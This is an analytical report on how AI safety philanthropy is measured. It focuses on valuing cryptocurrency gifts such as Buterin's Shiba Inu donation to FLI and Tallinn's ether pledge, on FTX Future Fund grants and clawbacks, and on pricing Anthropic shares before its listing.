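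The square-root rule gives a rough check on both numbers. In its logarithmic version, with a daily volatility of 20%, a loss of 25% corresponds to selling about five days' trading volume. For FLI's holding, that implies a market trading about $133 million a day, or under 2% of Shiba Inu's market capitalisation after the fall, which is believable for a token in a boom. By the same calculation, FLI would raise only $25 million if its holding equalled about 1,300 days' volume, in a market that traded just $500,000 a day. Both calculations extend the rule far beyond the evidence for it, but the gap between them is so wide that the forecast looks much too pessimistic for any active market.

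Secrecy may also have helped. Almost three years after the gift, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) described FLI's funds as previously unreported. If most traders in 2021 did not know how much FLI had to sell, they had less opportunity to sell first. The transfers were visible on the ledger, though, so a careful observer could have found out.

FLI also benefited from luck. Buterin feared that the bubble would burst, and if it had burst before FLI sold, $25 million might have been a reasonable forecast. The sale shows that a discount of 96% or more, based only on the bids visible on one day, can be badly wrong, but one successful sale does not show that a charity can normally expect three quarters of a meme coin's quoted value.

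### Where the money went

FLI did not keep most of the proceeds for long. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* show an investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022, more than FLI spent in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. That left about $391 million to grant, spend or keep, which is 59% of the gift's nominal value. Unless some of the loss fell on unsold tokens, it came from what FLI bought with the proceeds and not from the sale discount, so an estimate of later grants must allow for it separately.

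FLI's spending since the gift has been as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Grants | Other spending | Total | Received from related organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 16.1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 372.7 | 6.3 | 379.0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| 2024 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 17.4 | 21.1 |
| 2025 | 26.7 | 19.5 | 46.2 | 45.2 |

The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and the 2025 figures come from its *Financial Statements*.

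FLI's 2022 grants largely moved money between related organisations. That year its leaders set up the Lightcone Foundation, a Nevada charity with almost the same board as FLI. According to Siviq, another database of nonprofit tax returns, Lightcone received $162.6 million from related organisations in its first year, about $112.6 million of it in listed securities and the rest presumably in cash. Almost all of it must have come from Buterin's gift, because FLI had no other source of money on that scale.

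Even if FLI supplied all of Lightcone's money, that would account for only 44% of FLI's 2022 grants, and the other $210 million went elsewhere. FLI has several more affiliates, including the Future of Life Foundation, a research and grantmaking charity in California, and some of them may hold part of the endowment too. Anyone who wants to know how much of the gift remains would have to trace that $210 million as well as Lightcone's balance.

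FLI's reported support for the Future of Life Foundation is particularly confusing. FLI is legally a supporting organisation of the foundation, so its tax status depends on that support. Siviq's copy of FLI's 2024 return lists $17,399,051 of support for the foundation, which is exactly FLI's total expenses that year. But the return's list of actual grants does not include the foundation. FLI apparently counts all its spending as support for a mission that the two charities share. Lightcone did the same in 2022, reporting $10 million of support for the foundation but paying the money to someone else. Some accounts put transfers from FLI to the foundation at $58.8 million over 2022–2024, but that total may include entries of this kind, so it is not reliable evidence that FLI transferred cash.

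Lightcone's $10 million went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds (DAFs). According to its tax return, Lightcone set up a DAF there and advises on how the sponsor distributes the money. FLI had paid the same sponsor $10 million in 2021 and described the purpose in almost identical terms, so that payment probably went into a DAF too. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists two later payments from Lightcone, of $8.5 million and $2.25 million. In total, up to $30.8 million of the gift may have passed through DAFs. A sponsor's tax return does not link its grants to individual accounts, so outsiders cannot tell when this money reached a working charity, or which one.

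The donor-advised fund has a large effect on the 2021 figures, because the payment to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation made up 62% of FLI's expenses that year. Another $3.25 million went to the Improve the News Foundation, an affiliate that develops tools to help people judge the news. The only other organisation in the United States to receive a grant was the Future Society, which got $120,000 for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act.

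Lightcone has been returning the money to FLI since 2023, giving $4.25 million that year, $21.05 million in 2024 and $45.2 million in 2025. All of FLI's other donors together gave $624,714 in 2023, about $87,000 in 2024 and about $37,000 in 2025, so the 2021 gift still pays for almost everything FLI does.

This circular route makes the usual double counting of grants worse. If FLI sent a dollar to Lightcone in 2022, Lightcone returned it in 2025, and FLI then granted it to a research group, the dollar would be recorded as an expense three times before the research group spent it. The safest approach is to treat the affiliates as one funder and count only money that goes to outside recipients.

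The amount that remains is uncertain. FLI had $4.3 million at the end of 2025. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, mostly in listed securities. Kindora gives a later figure of $174.4 million, which appears to be Lightcone's total assets but is not reliably dated. If it describes the end of 2024, Lightcone paid out 26% of its assets to FLI alone in 2025. At that rate, the fund would last about four years without investment returns or new money. An estimate based on the 5% minimum payout for private foundations would have been far too low.

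### What counts as AI safety spending

Buterin now objects to the way FLI uses the money. When he made the gift, FLI had shown him a roadmap covering all the major existential risks, including biotechnology and nuclear weapons, along with work on peace and on helping people find the truth. He says FLI has since made cultural and political action its main method. He worries that its approach could lead to a ban on open-source AI and to the global dominance of a single company. He also argues that governments usually exempt their national security agencies from restrictions on dangerous technology, although those agencies are often a source of the danger. He still praises some of FLI's recent work, including a declaration on AI that drew support from across the political spectrum.

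FLI did not immediately reply to CoinDesk, the news outlet that published Malwa's article. Buterin reports that FLI justified the change to him by citing the rapid progress of AI and the need to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. On its finances page, FLI describes the gift as unconditional and states that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. He therefore has no control over the remaining money, despite his objections.

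The cause share depends on what is being estimated. An estimate of all philanthropy for reducing catastrophic risk from AI should include FLI's political work, because reducing that risk is the work's stated purpose. Buterin's complaint is largely that the work will be ineffective or harmful, but an estimate of spending does not have to settle that. An estimate of funding for technical research should exclude most of the political work.

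The 2024 figures show how much this choice matters. FLI's $17.4 million in expenses included $3.9 million for education and outreach through websites and media, and $3.0 million for policy research and advocacy. Direct lobbying, as US tax law defines it, came to only $401,201. Two payments, together about 10% of expenses, were clearly for technical work: $1.5 million to Mithril Security, which researches hardware and software security, and $365,000 for collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Other grants may also have paid for technical research, so the true share could be higher.

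Under a broad definition, even a cautious estimate of the AI share would be several times the narrow estimate. The grants clearly unrelated to AI were $619,861 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war and $169,000 for biodiversity conservation. Excluding only these would put the AI share at about 95%, which is too high because one $2.5 million grant supported more research on nuclear war as well as several AI groups, and FLI's staff also work on other risks.

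The mix changed again in 2025. FLI's grants rose from $7.3 million to $26.7 million, and its spending on media and outreach rose from $1.9 million to $5.8 million. An analyst who applied the 2024 cause share to 2025 would be assuming that much larger grants went to the same kinds of work. Each year's list of recipients is a much better basis for the estimate than Buterin's intentions in 2021.

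## Donors whose wealth is in cryptocurrency

Once FLI had sold its Shiba Inu tokens, their price no longer affected how much it could spend. If a donor keeps the tokens and gives some of their value away each year, the price matters every year, and so do the donor's taxes, debts and plans. The conversion formula then becomes

yearly AI safety grants = tokens held × price × fraction given × (1 − selling costs and tax) × cause share

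Suppose a donor holds 100,000 tokens at $2,000 each, gives 5% of the holding this year, loses 15% of that to selling costs and tax, and directs half of the rest to AI safety. The AI safety grants come to $4.25 million. If the price halves, the donor can halve the grants or keep them the same by giving 10% of the tokens. A fall in price may not reduce grants straight away, but keeping them steady uses up the holding faster.

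Capital gains tax gives these donors a reason to donate tokens instead of cash. Suppose a donor bought 1,000 tokens at $100 each, the price is now $2,000, and gains are taxed at 20%. If the donor sells the tokens for $2 million, they owe $380,000 in tax and have $1.62 million left to give. If they instead give the tokens to a charity that pays no tax on the sale, the charity can raise nearly the full $2 million.

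Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and co-founded FLI, donated cryptocurrency to Faculty, a London AI company. According to Kahn (2020), *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, the gift included 350 ether, worth about $434,000 when Faculty received them in January 2018. Faculty kept most of the cryptocurrency, so it took on the price risk. The 350 ether would have been worth less than $40,000 at ether's lowest price in 2020, and about $841,000 at the April 2026 price in Hostetler (2026), *Current price of Ethereum for April 22, 2026*.

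### Why net worth is a weak starting point

Multiplying a published estimate of a donor's fortune by a typical giving rate can produce a badly wrong figure, as Tallinn's case shows. Kahn cites another publication's estimate that he was worth $900 million in 2019. The overview that accompanies the widely used chart of AI safety funding still gave about $900 million after an update in January 2025. By November 2026, his investment in Anthropic had made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026).

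Tallinn gave away $4.3 million in 2020 and $51 million in 2024, or 0.5% and 5.7% of a $900 million net worth. An analyst who applied the 2020 rate to the same net worth in 2024 would have underestimated his giving by a factor of twelve.

The makeup of the fortune is also unclear. Tallinn told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. In EstBAN's *Interview with Jaan Tallinn* (2021), he called his cryptocurrency investments his "most ridiculous" ones and warned that his answer might change the next day. He had also put more than €100 million into start-ups, most of which have no public price. The mix matters because ether's yearly low rose about twentyfold between 2020 and 2024. If he had held $100 million of ether at the 2020 low and sold none of it, it would have been worth about $2 billion at the 2024 low.

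Estimates of a donor's wealth based on tokens found on a public ledger can be wrong because the ledger does not show loans or most hedges, which are investments that gain value when the tokens lose it. Suppose a donor owns 100,000 ether at $2,000 each and has agreed to sell 60,000 of them at that price in a year. The donor would lose $40 million if the price halved and gain $80 million if it doubled, compared with $100 million and $200 million without the hedge. A donor who has borrowed heavily against the tokens may have to sell them after a price fall and have little left to give.

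### Tallinn's pledge

Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes grants to protect humanity's long-term future and is one of the largest funders of AI safety. In 2020, he committed in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* to give, in each of the next five years, at least the value of 20,000 ether at that year's lowest price. He published the results in *Jaan Tallinn’s 2020 Philanthropy Overview* and in similar overviews for 2021 through 2024.

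| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum commitment | Amount given | Multiple of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $110 | About $2 million | $4.3 million | About 2 |
| 2021 | $718 | $14.4 million | $22 million | 1.5 |
| 2022 | $994 | $19.9 million | $23 million | 1.2 |
| 2023 | $1,190 | $23.8 million | $44 million | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42.0 million | $51 million | 1.2 |

The 2020 price is inferred from Tallinn's statement that he gave about twice his minimum. The amounts are what he calls endpoint grants, and they differ slightly in what they include. For example, the 2024 figure leaves out $2.0 million of administration and software development, while the 2023 figure includes $0.8 million of such costs. The 2021 figure includes $1.9 million for organisations that make grants themselves, and Tallinn notes that some of this may not belong in that year's total.

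The pledge protected Tallinn from promising more than his tokens could pay for. If he set aside 20,000 ether each January, he could sell them on any day of the year and, before tax, raise at least the minimum he had pledged. Price impact would hardly matter, since the square-root rule implies that selling $42 million would cost about 0.2% if the market traded $10 billion of ether a day with daily volatility of 4%.

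The yearly low makes the commitment much harder to forecast, however. If the logarithm of the price follows a random walk with no trend, the year's low has an even chance of being below

starting price × e^(−0.67 · s)

where s is annual volatility. With s = 80%, that is about 41% below the starting price. An analyst who saw ether at $2,000 on 1 January should therefore have expected a commitment of around $23 million, not $40 million.

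For outsiders, the pledge was still a far better guide than net worth. Tallinn always gave more than the minimum, but never much more than double it. The overviews also imply that he needed to sell at most about 155,000 ether over the five years, before tax, even if he funded everything by selling at each year's lowest price. This does not show what fraction of his holding he sold, because the pledge fixed how much he would give, not how much he owned.

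### Whether his giving followed the price

Tallinn's giving correlates strongly with ether's yearly low (about 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight line), but even more strongly with the calendar year (0.97). Anything that grew steadily from 2020 to 2024 would appear to explain his giving, including the number of AI safety groups that needed money. The pledge also tied his minimum giving to ether's price, so some correlation was to be expected.

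The yearly changes in his giving fit the price less well. Ether's low rose by 20% from 2022 to 2023, while his giving rose by 91%. The next year the low rose by 76% and his giving by only 16%. Changes in market prices over the whole year also match his giving only some of the time. Bitcoin and ether each lost roughly two thirds of their value during 2022, but he gave slightly more than in 2021. Both recovered strongly in 2023, when his giving nearly doubled. Bitcoin more than doubled again in 2024, while his giving grew slowly.

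Tallinn's 2021 overview gives some direct evidence that the price of ether matters. In it he mentioned a substantial charitable project that he had not yet counted. He thought he would probably report it later if the price held, because SFF's grant process alone could not handle such an amount. A higher price would therefore have led him to look for other ways to give. The delay also means that his yearly totals depend partly on when he chose to report a project.

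Five yearly totals from one donor are too few to separate the effect of the price from the growth of the field or changes in Tallinn's views. At most, they show that higher prices raised his minimum and probably allowed him to give more, while the 2022 crash did not make him give less. An estimate that cut his giving by two thirds after that crash would have been far too low.

The pledge ended in 2024, and Tallinn has not described a plan for spending the rest. When asked for one in the comments on his 2024 overview, he replied that he had none and was very uncertain how soon powerful AI would arrive. He had pledged at least $10 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant round. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $34.3 million in recommended grants, more than three times that minimum. Ether traded at about $1,756 in April 2025, so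 under the old formula he would have had to give at most $35 million for the whole year. The round is only part of his giving, and some of its recommendations may not have become grants.

Not all of Tallinn's giving goes to AI safety. SFF made about $30 million of AI safety grants in 2023, equivalent to 68% of the $44 million he gave that year. This is only a rough guide to AI safety's share of his giving, because SFF has other donors and he also gives outside SFF.

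### Gifts that became cash quickly

In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, received $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor and about $4 million from Buterin. MIRI sold the tokens quickly, so these figures are close to what it could spend. An estimate needs little or no discount for the sale, and the 2022 crash did not reduce the gifts' value.

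The two gifts totaled $19.6 million, nearly as much as Tallinn gave to all causes that year. They were also larger than the average yearly increase of about $13 million in the widely used chart of AI safety funding. A few donors giving during a boom can therefore produce a jump in the total that has little to do with the field's regular income. MIRI could spread the money over several years, but it had no reason to expect similar gifts each year.

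### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund operated from February 2022 until FTX collapsed that November. Its public database listed $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine of Cornell University to work on alignment theory. Smaller grants included $250,000 for a survey of experts on when AI would exceed human performance.

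The widely used chart of AI safety funding puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $32 million for February to August 2022, based on that database, with about $20 million from before July. The chart leaves out grants made after 1 August because recipients had to return many of them in the bankruptcy. This is sensible, but the $32 million is a total of awards, and the fund may not have paid all of them. Ought's grant makes up 16% of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on what happened to a few large awards.

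Charities that received FTX money before the August cut-off could also face claims. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover certain payments made to creditors in the 90 days before the filing, a period that began in mid-August. But the estate can also try to recover gifts made in the two years before the filing, if the giver was insolvent at the time and received nothing of comparable value in return. Every grant that FTX money paid for in 2022 falls within those two years.

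Such a claim does much more damage than a fall in price. If the tokens donated to MIRI had lost 90% of their value a month after MIRI sold them, MIRI would have owed nothing. But a Future Fund grantee that had already spent its grant on salaries might have to repay the estate out of other donors' money. The bankruptcy could therefore reduce work in later years by more than the value of the grants the fund failed to pay.

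The conversion formula has no factor for this risk, because it treats a completed transfer as final. For money from an insolvent donor, an analyst should use

lasting grants = grants awarded × fraction paid × (1 − fraction returned)

If, for illustration, the fund had paid 80% of the $32 million and recipients had returned a quarter of what they received, they would have kept $19.2 million. Legal costs would reduce the benefit further, and some charities may have left money unspent for years in case they had to return it.

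The grants were small compared with what people had expected from FTX, based on the fortunes of the exchange's owners. FTX's collapse removed several hundred million dollars a year of expected future funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and supports many causes besides AI safety. An estimate based on the owners' wealth would have placed the fund among the largest AI safety donors for years to come, while counting only cash received would have shown a single year of modest grants.

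### FTX's Anthropic shares

FTX also owned about 8% of Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) dates the investment to 2021. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, though that sum may not cover every sale. If it covers the full 8%, the buyers valued Anthropic at about $11 billion. If it covers only two thirds of the stake, the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion.

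The same shares would have been worth far more by November 2026, when Anthropic listed at $83 a share. Their value depends on dilution, the fall in each holder's percentage when a company issues new shares. The table shows the value if the stake had stayed at 8% and if dilution had halved it to 4%.

| Valuation of Anthropic | Value of an 8% stake | Value of a 4% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $183 billion (Series F funding round) | $14.6 billion | $7.3 billion |
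| $380 billion (Series G, February 2026) | $30.4 billion | $15.2 billion |
| $965 billion (Series H, May 2026) | $77.2 billion | $38.6 billion |
| About $1.5 trillion (offer price, November 2026) | $120 billion | $60 billion |

The 8% column is too high for the later dates. Anthropic raised $30 billion in Series G and $65 billion in Series H, and *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion in its listing. If it issued new shares for all of that money, the two rounds and the listing alone would have reduced an 8% stake to about 6.5%, worth $97 billion at the offer price. Earlier rounds and stock awards to staff reduced it further. A reasonable range is $60–97 billion, or roughly 45 to 110 times what the estate received, allowing for the possibility that the $884 million covered only two thirds of the stake.

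The share count matters here too. Cameron values Anthropic at $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, less than the $1.5 trillion at the offer price, even though the shares had risen from $83 to $97.17. The lower figure is evidently not fully diluted, so multiplying it by a fully diluted percentage would understate the stake.

The estate had good reasons to sell in 2024. It owed money to FTX's customers, and nobody could be confident that a young private company would grow a hundredfold. But its sale brought in only 1–2% of what the shares would have been worth less than three years later, so the sale date mattered far more than any plausible discount. The difference is not lost philanthropy, because FTX's creditors had first claim on the shares and the Future Fund had already closed.

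## How the valuation rule changes totals for past years

The estimated change in philanthropic funding for AI safety between 2021 and 2022 depends on how Buterin's gift to FLI is treated. With the same grant databases and tax returns, changing only that treatment gives a total that rises by 31%, falls by 84% or more than quadruples. Few published tallies state a rule for such gifts, so a reader comparing two of them may mistake a difference in method for a change in funding.

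### How published tallies treat volatile gifts

The widely used chart of AI safety funding comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023). The original chart counted only grants by the main funds, which came to $90.8 million in 2021 and $118.7 million in 2022. An update in January 2025 added some large cryptocurrency gifts under "Other", including about $15 million to MIRI and $25 million to FLI, but left out FLI's $665 million gift.

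The $25 million was almost certainly part of that gift. FLI reported $670.5 million of contributions for 2021, and all but $4.6 million of this was noncash, mostly Buterin's tokens. Judging by its accounts and the returns on ProPublica, FLI did not receive more than $3.3 million from outside its own group of organisations in any other year from 2014 to 2025. The chart therefore seems to include only about 4% of Buterin's gift.

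Even under this partial treatment, counting both the $15 million and the $25 million in 2021 raises that year's total to about $131 million and turns the 31% rise from 2021 to 2022 into a 9% fall.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates FLI's 2024 contribution at $5 million, based on the grant programmes FLI announced that year. FLI granted $7.3 million and spent $17.4 million in total, nearly all of it from Buterin's gift. The paper's chart may therefore count some dollars twice, first as a gift to FLI and then as a grant from it.

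An older tally, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), has a clearer rule. It tries to count money when the work happens, not when a funder announces a grant. It assumes that the researchers who won FLI's first grants, awarded in 2015, spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On this basis, the field's spending doubled from $3.3 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016. McAleese lists a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to FLI in 2015. Counting that gift in 2015 would have quadrupled the year's total and shown a fall in 2016. It is also unclear whether FLI received the money in 2015. Its tax returns show $2.1 million of contributions for that year and $12.8 million for the five years to 2019, so most of Musk's gift either arrived later or reached researchers by another route.

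*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) counts only itemised grants in its funding totals, excluding pledges and donors' overall totals so that no dollar is counted twice. The totals add up to about $764 million through June 2026. Subtracting the amounts it reports for other periods leaves about $59 million for 2020 and 2021 combined, which is too little to include Buterin's gift. The rule also misses many ordinary grants. The same work puts Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety at $81.7 million in 2021 alone.

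Other recent tallies are less explicit about valuation. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from Manifund, a platform where donors fund public proposals, lists what each funder donated in 2025 and expects to donate in 2026. It says many figures are best guesses but gives no rule for valuing volatile gifts. Its main table omits FLI, though it notes $7.08 million of FLI grants for 2025. FLI's audited accounts show $26.7 million of grants and $46.2 million of total spending. The difference may include payments to affiliates or grants missing from FLI's public list. If all $46.2 million went to outsiders or FLI's own work, FLI would rank third among the funders with a 2025 figure, behind Coefficient Giving at $409 million and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, at $60 million.

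Manifund also runs Trace, a grants database that covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*. By 1 November the total was $3.5 billion, and most of the increase probably came from better coverage, not new giving. Manifund draws on the tax returns of both FLI and its affiliate Lightcone, and on the archived FTX grant list. Its description of these sources gives no rule for transfers between affiliates, so users of the data would need to check how it handles the $372.7 million of grants that FLI reported for 2022, equal to 13% of the database's total at launch.

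### Four possible rules

A tally could enter a large gift of tokens in at least four ways.

| Rule | Amount entered each year | Question it answers | What it misstates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal value | Quoted value of the tokens that charities received | How much wealth did donors hand over, at market prices? | The cash available, and when it pays for work |
| Cash realised | Proceeds from the tokens that charities sold | How much spending power did charities gain? | When the money pays for work, and the value of unsold tokens |
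| Fixed payout | A set fraction of what remains of the fund | How much could the fund support each year? | What its managers actually choose to spend |
| Grants and spending | Money granted to others or spent directly | How much did philanthropy pay out? | The reserves left for later years |

The nominal rule is the easiest to apply because the figure is in the charity's tax return. The cash rule corrects the price but requires the sale dates, which FLI has not published. Both rules count the whole gift in one or two years and none of it in the years when the charity spends it on salaries.

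The fixed-payout rule spreads the gift out. With a starting fund F, a payout rate p and no investment returns, the entry after n years is

p · F · (1 − p)ⁿ

For F = $500 million and p = 5%, the rule gives $25.0 million in 2021, $23.8 million in 2022, $22.6 million in 2023, $21.4 million in 2024 and $20.4 million in 2025. The 2023 figure is 38% higher than FLI's actual spending and the 2025 figure is less than half of it, but the total for 2023 to 2025 is within a fifth of what FLI spent. The payout rate is also a guess. One reader of McAleese's overview assumed that FLI would spend 10% of $500 million each year and expected this to raise the field's total by about half. FLI didn't spend close to $50 million a year until 2025.

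The spending rule comes closest to measuring the work that donors pay for, but grant databases apply it only loosely because they usually record multi-year grants in the year they are awarded. The chart counts all of Open Philanthropy's five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021. Spreading it evenly over the five years would lower the 2021 total to $82.0 million, raise the 2022 total to $120.9 million, and increase growth between the two years from 31% to 47%.

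### Recounting 2021 and 2022

The table below adds the FLI gift to the main funds' grants, in millions of dollars. It counts the whole gift as AI safety money, which somewhat overstates the total because FLI also works on other risks. The cash row uses Buterin's round figure of $500 million.

| Treatment of the FLI gift | 2021 total | 2022 total | Change | Largest funder's share, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
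| Left out | 90.8 | 118.7 | +31% | Open Philanthropy, 90% |
| Nominal value | 756.6 | 118.7 | −84% | Buterin, 88% |
| Cash realised | 590.8 | 118.7 | −80% | Buterin, 85% |
| 5% payout | 115.8 | 142.5 | +23% | Open Philanthropy, 71% |
| FLI's spending as reported | 106.9 | 497.7 | +366% | Open Philanthropy, 76% |
| FLI's spending outside its group, low estimate | 93.6 | 125.0 | +34% | Open Philanthropy, 87% |

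The sale discount has little effect on the trend, far less than the choice of which year to count the tokens in. Replacing the nominal value with the cash proceeds lowers the 2021 total by $166 million, but funding still appears to fall sharply the next year. If FLI sold its last tokens in 2022, the fall is about 70% instead of 80%.

FLI's reported spending gives the most misleading growth rate, because much of the $379.0 million for 2022 only moved between related organisations. Up to $162.6 million went to Lightcone. The nonprofit database Cause IQ shows that the Future of Life Foundation, another affiliate, received $25.0 million that year, probably also from FLI. The recipients of the remaining grants, about $185 million, are unclear.

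The low estimate in the last row assumes that this $185 million also stayed within the group, so for 2022 it counts only the $6.3 million FLI spent on its own programmes and administration. For 2021 it removes the $10 million that probably went into a donor-advised fund and $3.25 million for an affiliate, leaving $2.8 million. If all $185 million went to outside charities in 2022, the field's total for that year was $310 million, more than three times the 2021 figure. This seems unlikely, because FLI granted less than $10 million in each of the next two years, but the tax data seen so far do not rule it out.

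MIRI's cryptocurrency gifts have a smaller effect. MIRI sold its tokens quickly, so the nominal and cash rules both add about $19.6 million to the 2021 total. If the FLI gift is excluded, this addition reduces growth in 2022 from 31% to 8%. Under the spending rule, the effect depends on how fast MIRI spent the money.

### Recounting the FTX grants

The 2022 total also depends on the FTX Future Fund, whose AI safety grants McAleese puts at $32 million. *A genealogy of AI safety* identifies only $18.7 million of specific AI safety grants, including $6.6 million to Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. The $13 million gap comes from how one identifies AI safety grants and is separate from whether those grants were paid.

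There is no public total for how much of the $32 million the fund paid or how much recipients gave back, so the next table reuses the earlier illustrative rates for both. As before, amounts are in millions of dollars and exclude the FLI gift.

| FTX grants counted | Amount | 2022 total | Change from 2021 | Open Philanthropy's share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 32.0 | 118.7 | +31% | 61% |
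| As paid, if the fund paid 80% | 25.6 | 112.3 | +24% | 65% |
| Net of returns, if recipients also gave back a quarter | 19.2 | 105.9 | +17% | 69% |
| None | 0 | 86.7 | −4% | 84% |

Funding grew in 2022 if recipients kept at least $4 million, or about 13% of what the fund had announced. They probably did, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

Estimates also have to assign returned money to a year, and the right year depends on what they measure. An estimate of how much lasting support donors gave in 2022 should subtract the money from the 2022 figure, even if charities returned it later. An estimate of what charities could spend each year should subtract it in the year they returned it, because a charity that spent its grant in 2022 and repaid it in 2024 did the work in 2022 and had less to spend in 2024.

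### Whether to leave large gifts out

The main reason to leave the FLI gift out of a chart is that it hides everything else. The main funds' total grew by about $13 million in an average year, so the gift's nominal value equals roughly fifty years of growth. Averaging over several years doesn't solve the problem. The average for 2021 and 2022 is $438 million a year with the gift at nominal value and $105 million without it, and neither figure would help a charity much in estimating what it could raise in 2023.

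FLI had also spent hardly any of the money by the end of 2021. But this justifies leaving the gift out of the 2021 total only if the tally includes the spending when it happens. FLI spent $79.9 million from 2023 to 2025, nearly all of it from the gift. A tally that omits both the gift in 2021 and FLI in later years never includes that money.

Incomplete coverage can also create a false trend. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which covers effective altruism as a whole, first reported a steady decline in grantmaking since 2022. It withdrew that conclusion after adding more funders, but the additions also made recent years harder to compare with earlier ones.

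The case for including the gift is that omitting it leaves out reserves and makes the field look poorer than it was. At the end of 2021, FLI had net assets of $537.1 million, nearly six times what the main funds granted that year. A researcher choosing a career or a donor deciding which funding gap to fill would want to know that.

However, it is a stretch to say the field controls this money. The leaders of FLI and its affiliates control it, and other AI safety groups can't draw on it without their agreement. Its value can also fall before anyone spends it. FLI's investment loss in 2022 was larger than the total grants from all the main funds that year.

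The best solution is to publish two series, one for yearly spending and one for year-end reserves. For 2021, FLI would show about $3 million of spending outside its group and $537 million of reserves. The spending series would show a fairly steady trend, and the reserves series would show the large gift and the later losses. Producing both takes more work because the analyst has to combine the accounts of FLI's affiliates, but neither requires guessing payout rates.

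### Claims that AI safety is underfunded or overfunded

Under the nominal rule, funding totals $757 million in 2021, more than eight times the chart's original total, and then falls 84% in 2022. The 2021 total would suggest that the field had more money than it could use, and the fall would suggest an emergency, even though most AI safety groups could have had the same budgets in both years.

Leaving the gift out makes the field look more underfunded, but often only slightly. If the 2024 chart included all of FLI's $17.4 million of spending instead of $5 million, its total would rise 11%, from $111.2 million to $123.6 million. Someone who thought $111 million was far too little would probably think the same of $124 million. The choice of rule matters even less to the claim that the field depends on one donor, because a single funder provides at least 71% of the 2021 total under every rule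 in the table. Depending on the rule, that funder is either Open Philanthropy or Buterin.

Critics who think the field has too much money tend to count pledges. The headline figure in the Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* combines past spending with pledges, which make up 86% of the total. This standard is looser than even the nominal rule, which counts an asset only once the charity owns it.

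It is hard to tell from any total whether a particular funder can pay for good proposals. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* gives an example from September 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for AI safety and other long-term risks, reported a gap of $450,000 a month for the next six months. That comes to $2.7 million, less than 2% of the $147.7 million that Lightcone held at the end of 2022. Lightcone's reserve was for similar purposes, but adding it to the field's total would have made the fund's shortage harder to see without reducing it.

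## Pricing stakes in AI companies before they are listed

The Bull Moose Project's headline total includes $37.8 billion of pledges. That number matches a figure in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article about the fortunes of Anthropic's seven co-founders, and probably came from there. By November the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, although they had not promised a larger fraction of their shares. Anthropic had no public share price until that month, so every earlier estimate depended on a price that a few people had negotiated in private.

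### How a funding round produces a valuation

A company's post-money valuation is the price per share paid by new investors multiplied by the fully diluted share count. It includes the cash just raised, while the pre-money valuation excludes it. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, or $350 billion pre-money. Both valuations imply the same price per share. The investors bought about 8% of the company, and the press used their price to value the unsold 92%.

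These investors usually buy preferred shares, while founders and staff mostly hold common shares. Preferred shares typically carry a liquidation preference, which means that if someone buys the company or it closes, preferred holders can either take back their original investment before common holders receive anything or convert to common shares and split the proceeds equally. A headline valuation does not account for this difference between the two kinds of shares.

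Suppose a company has 90 million common shares and sells 10 million new preferred shares at $10 each. Its headline valuation is $1 billion. It then has an even chance of selling itself for $1.5 billion or for $50 million. At $1.5 billion the preferred holders convert, and every share receives $15. At $50 million the preferred holders take everything, which gives them $5 a share. The expected values are

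preferred share = ½ × $15 + ½ × $5 = $10

common share = ½ × $15 + ½ × $0 = $7.50

The investors paid a fair price for their shares, but a common share is worth a quarter less than theirs, so the whole company is worth $775 million rather than $1 billion.

The gap shrinks when the preferred investors' money is small compared with the company's value. Anthropic's Series H round of May 2026 raised $65 billion at $965 billion, so its buyers received about 7% of the company. If their shares carried a standard preference and someone bought Anthropic for half that valuation, the Series H investors would get back $65 billion, instead of the $32.5 billion they would get if every share were paid equally. All the other holders together would receive about 7% less. That is a modest loss in a bad outcome, so the preference probably reduced the value of Anthropic's common shares by only a few percent.

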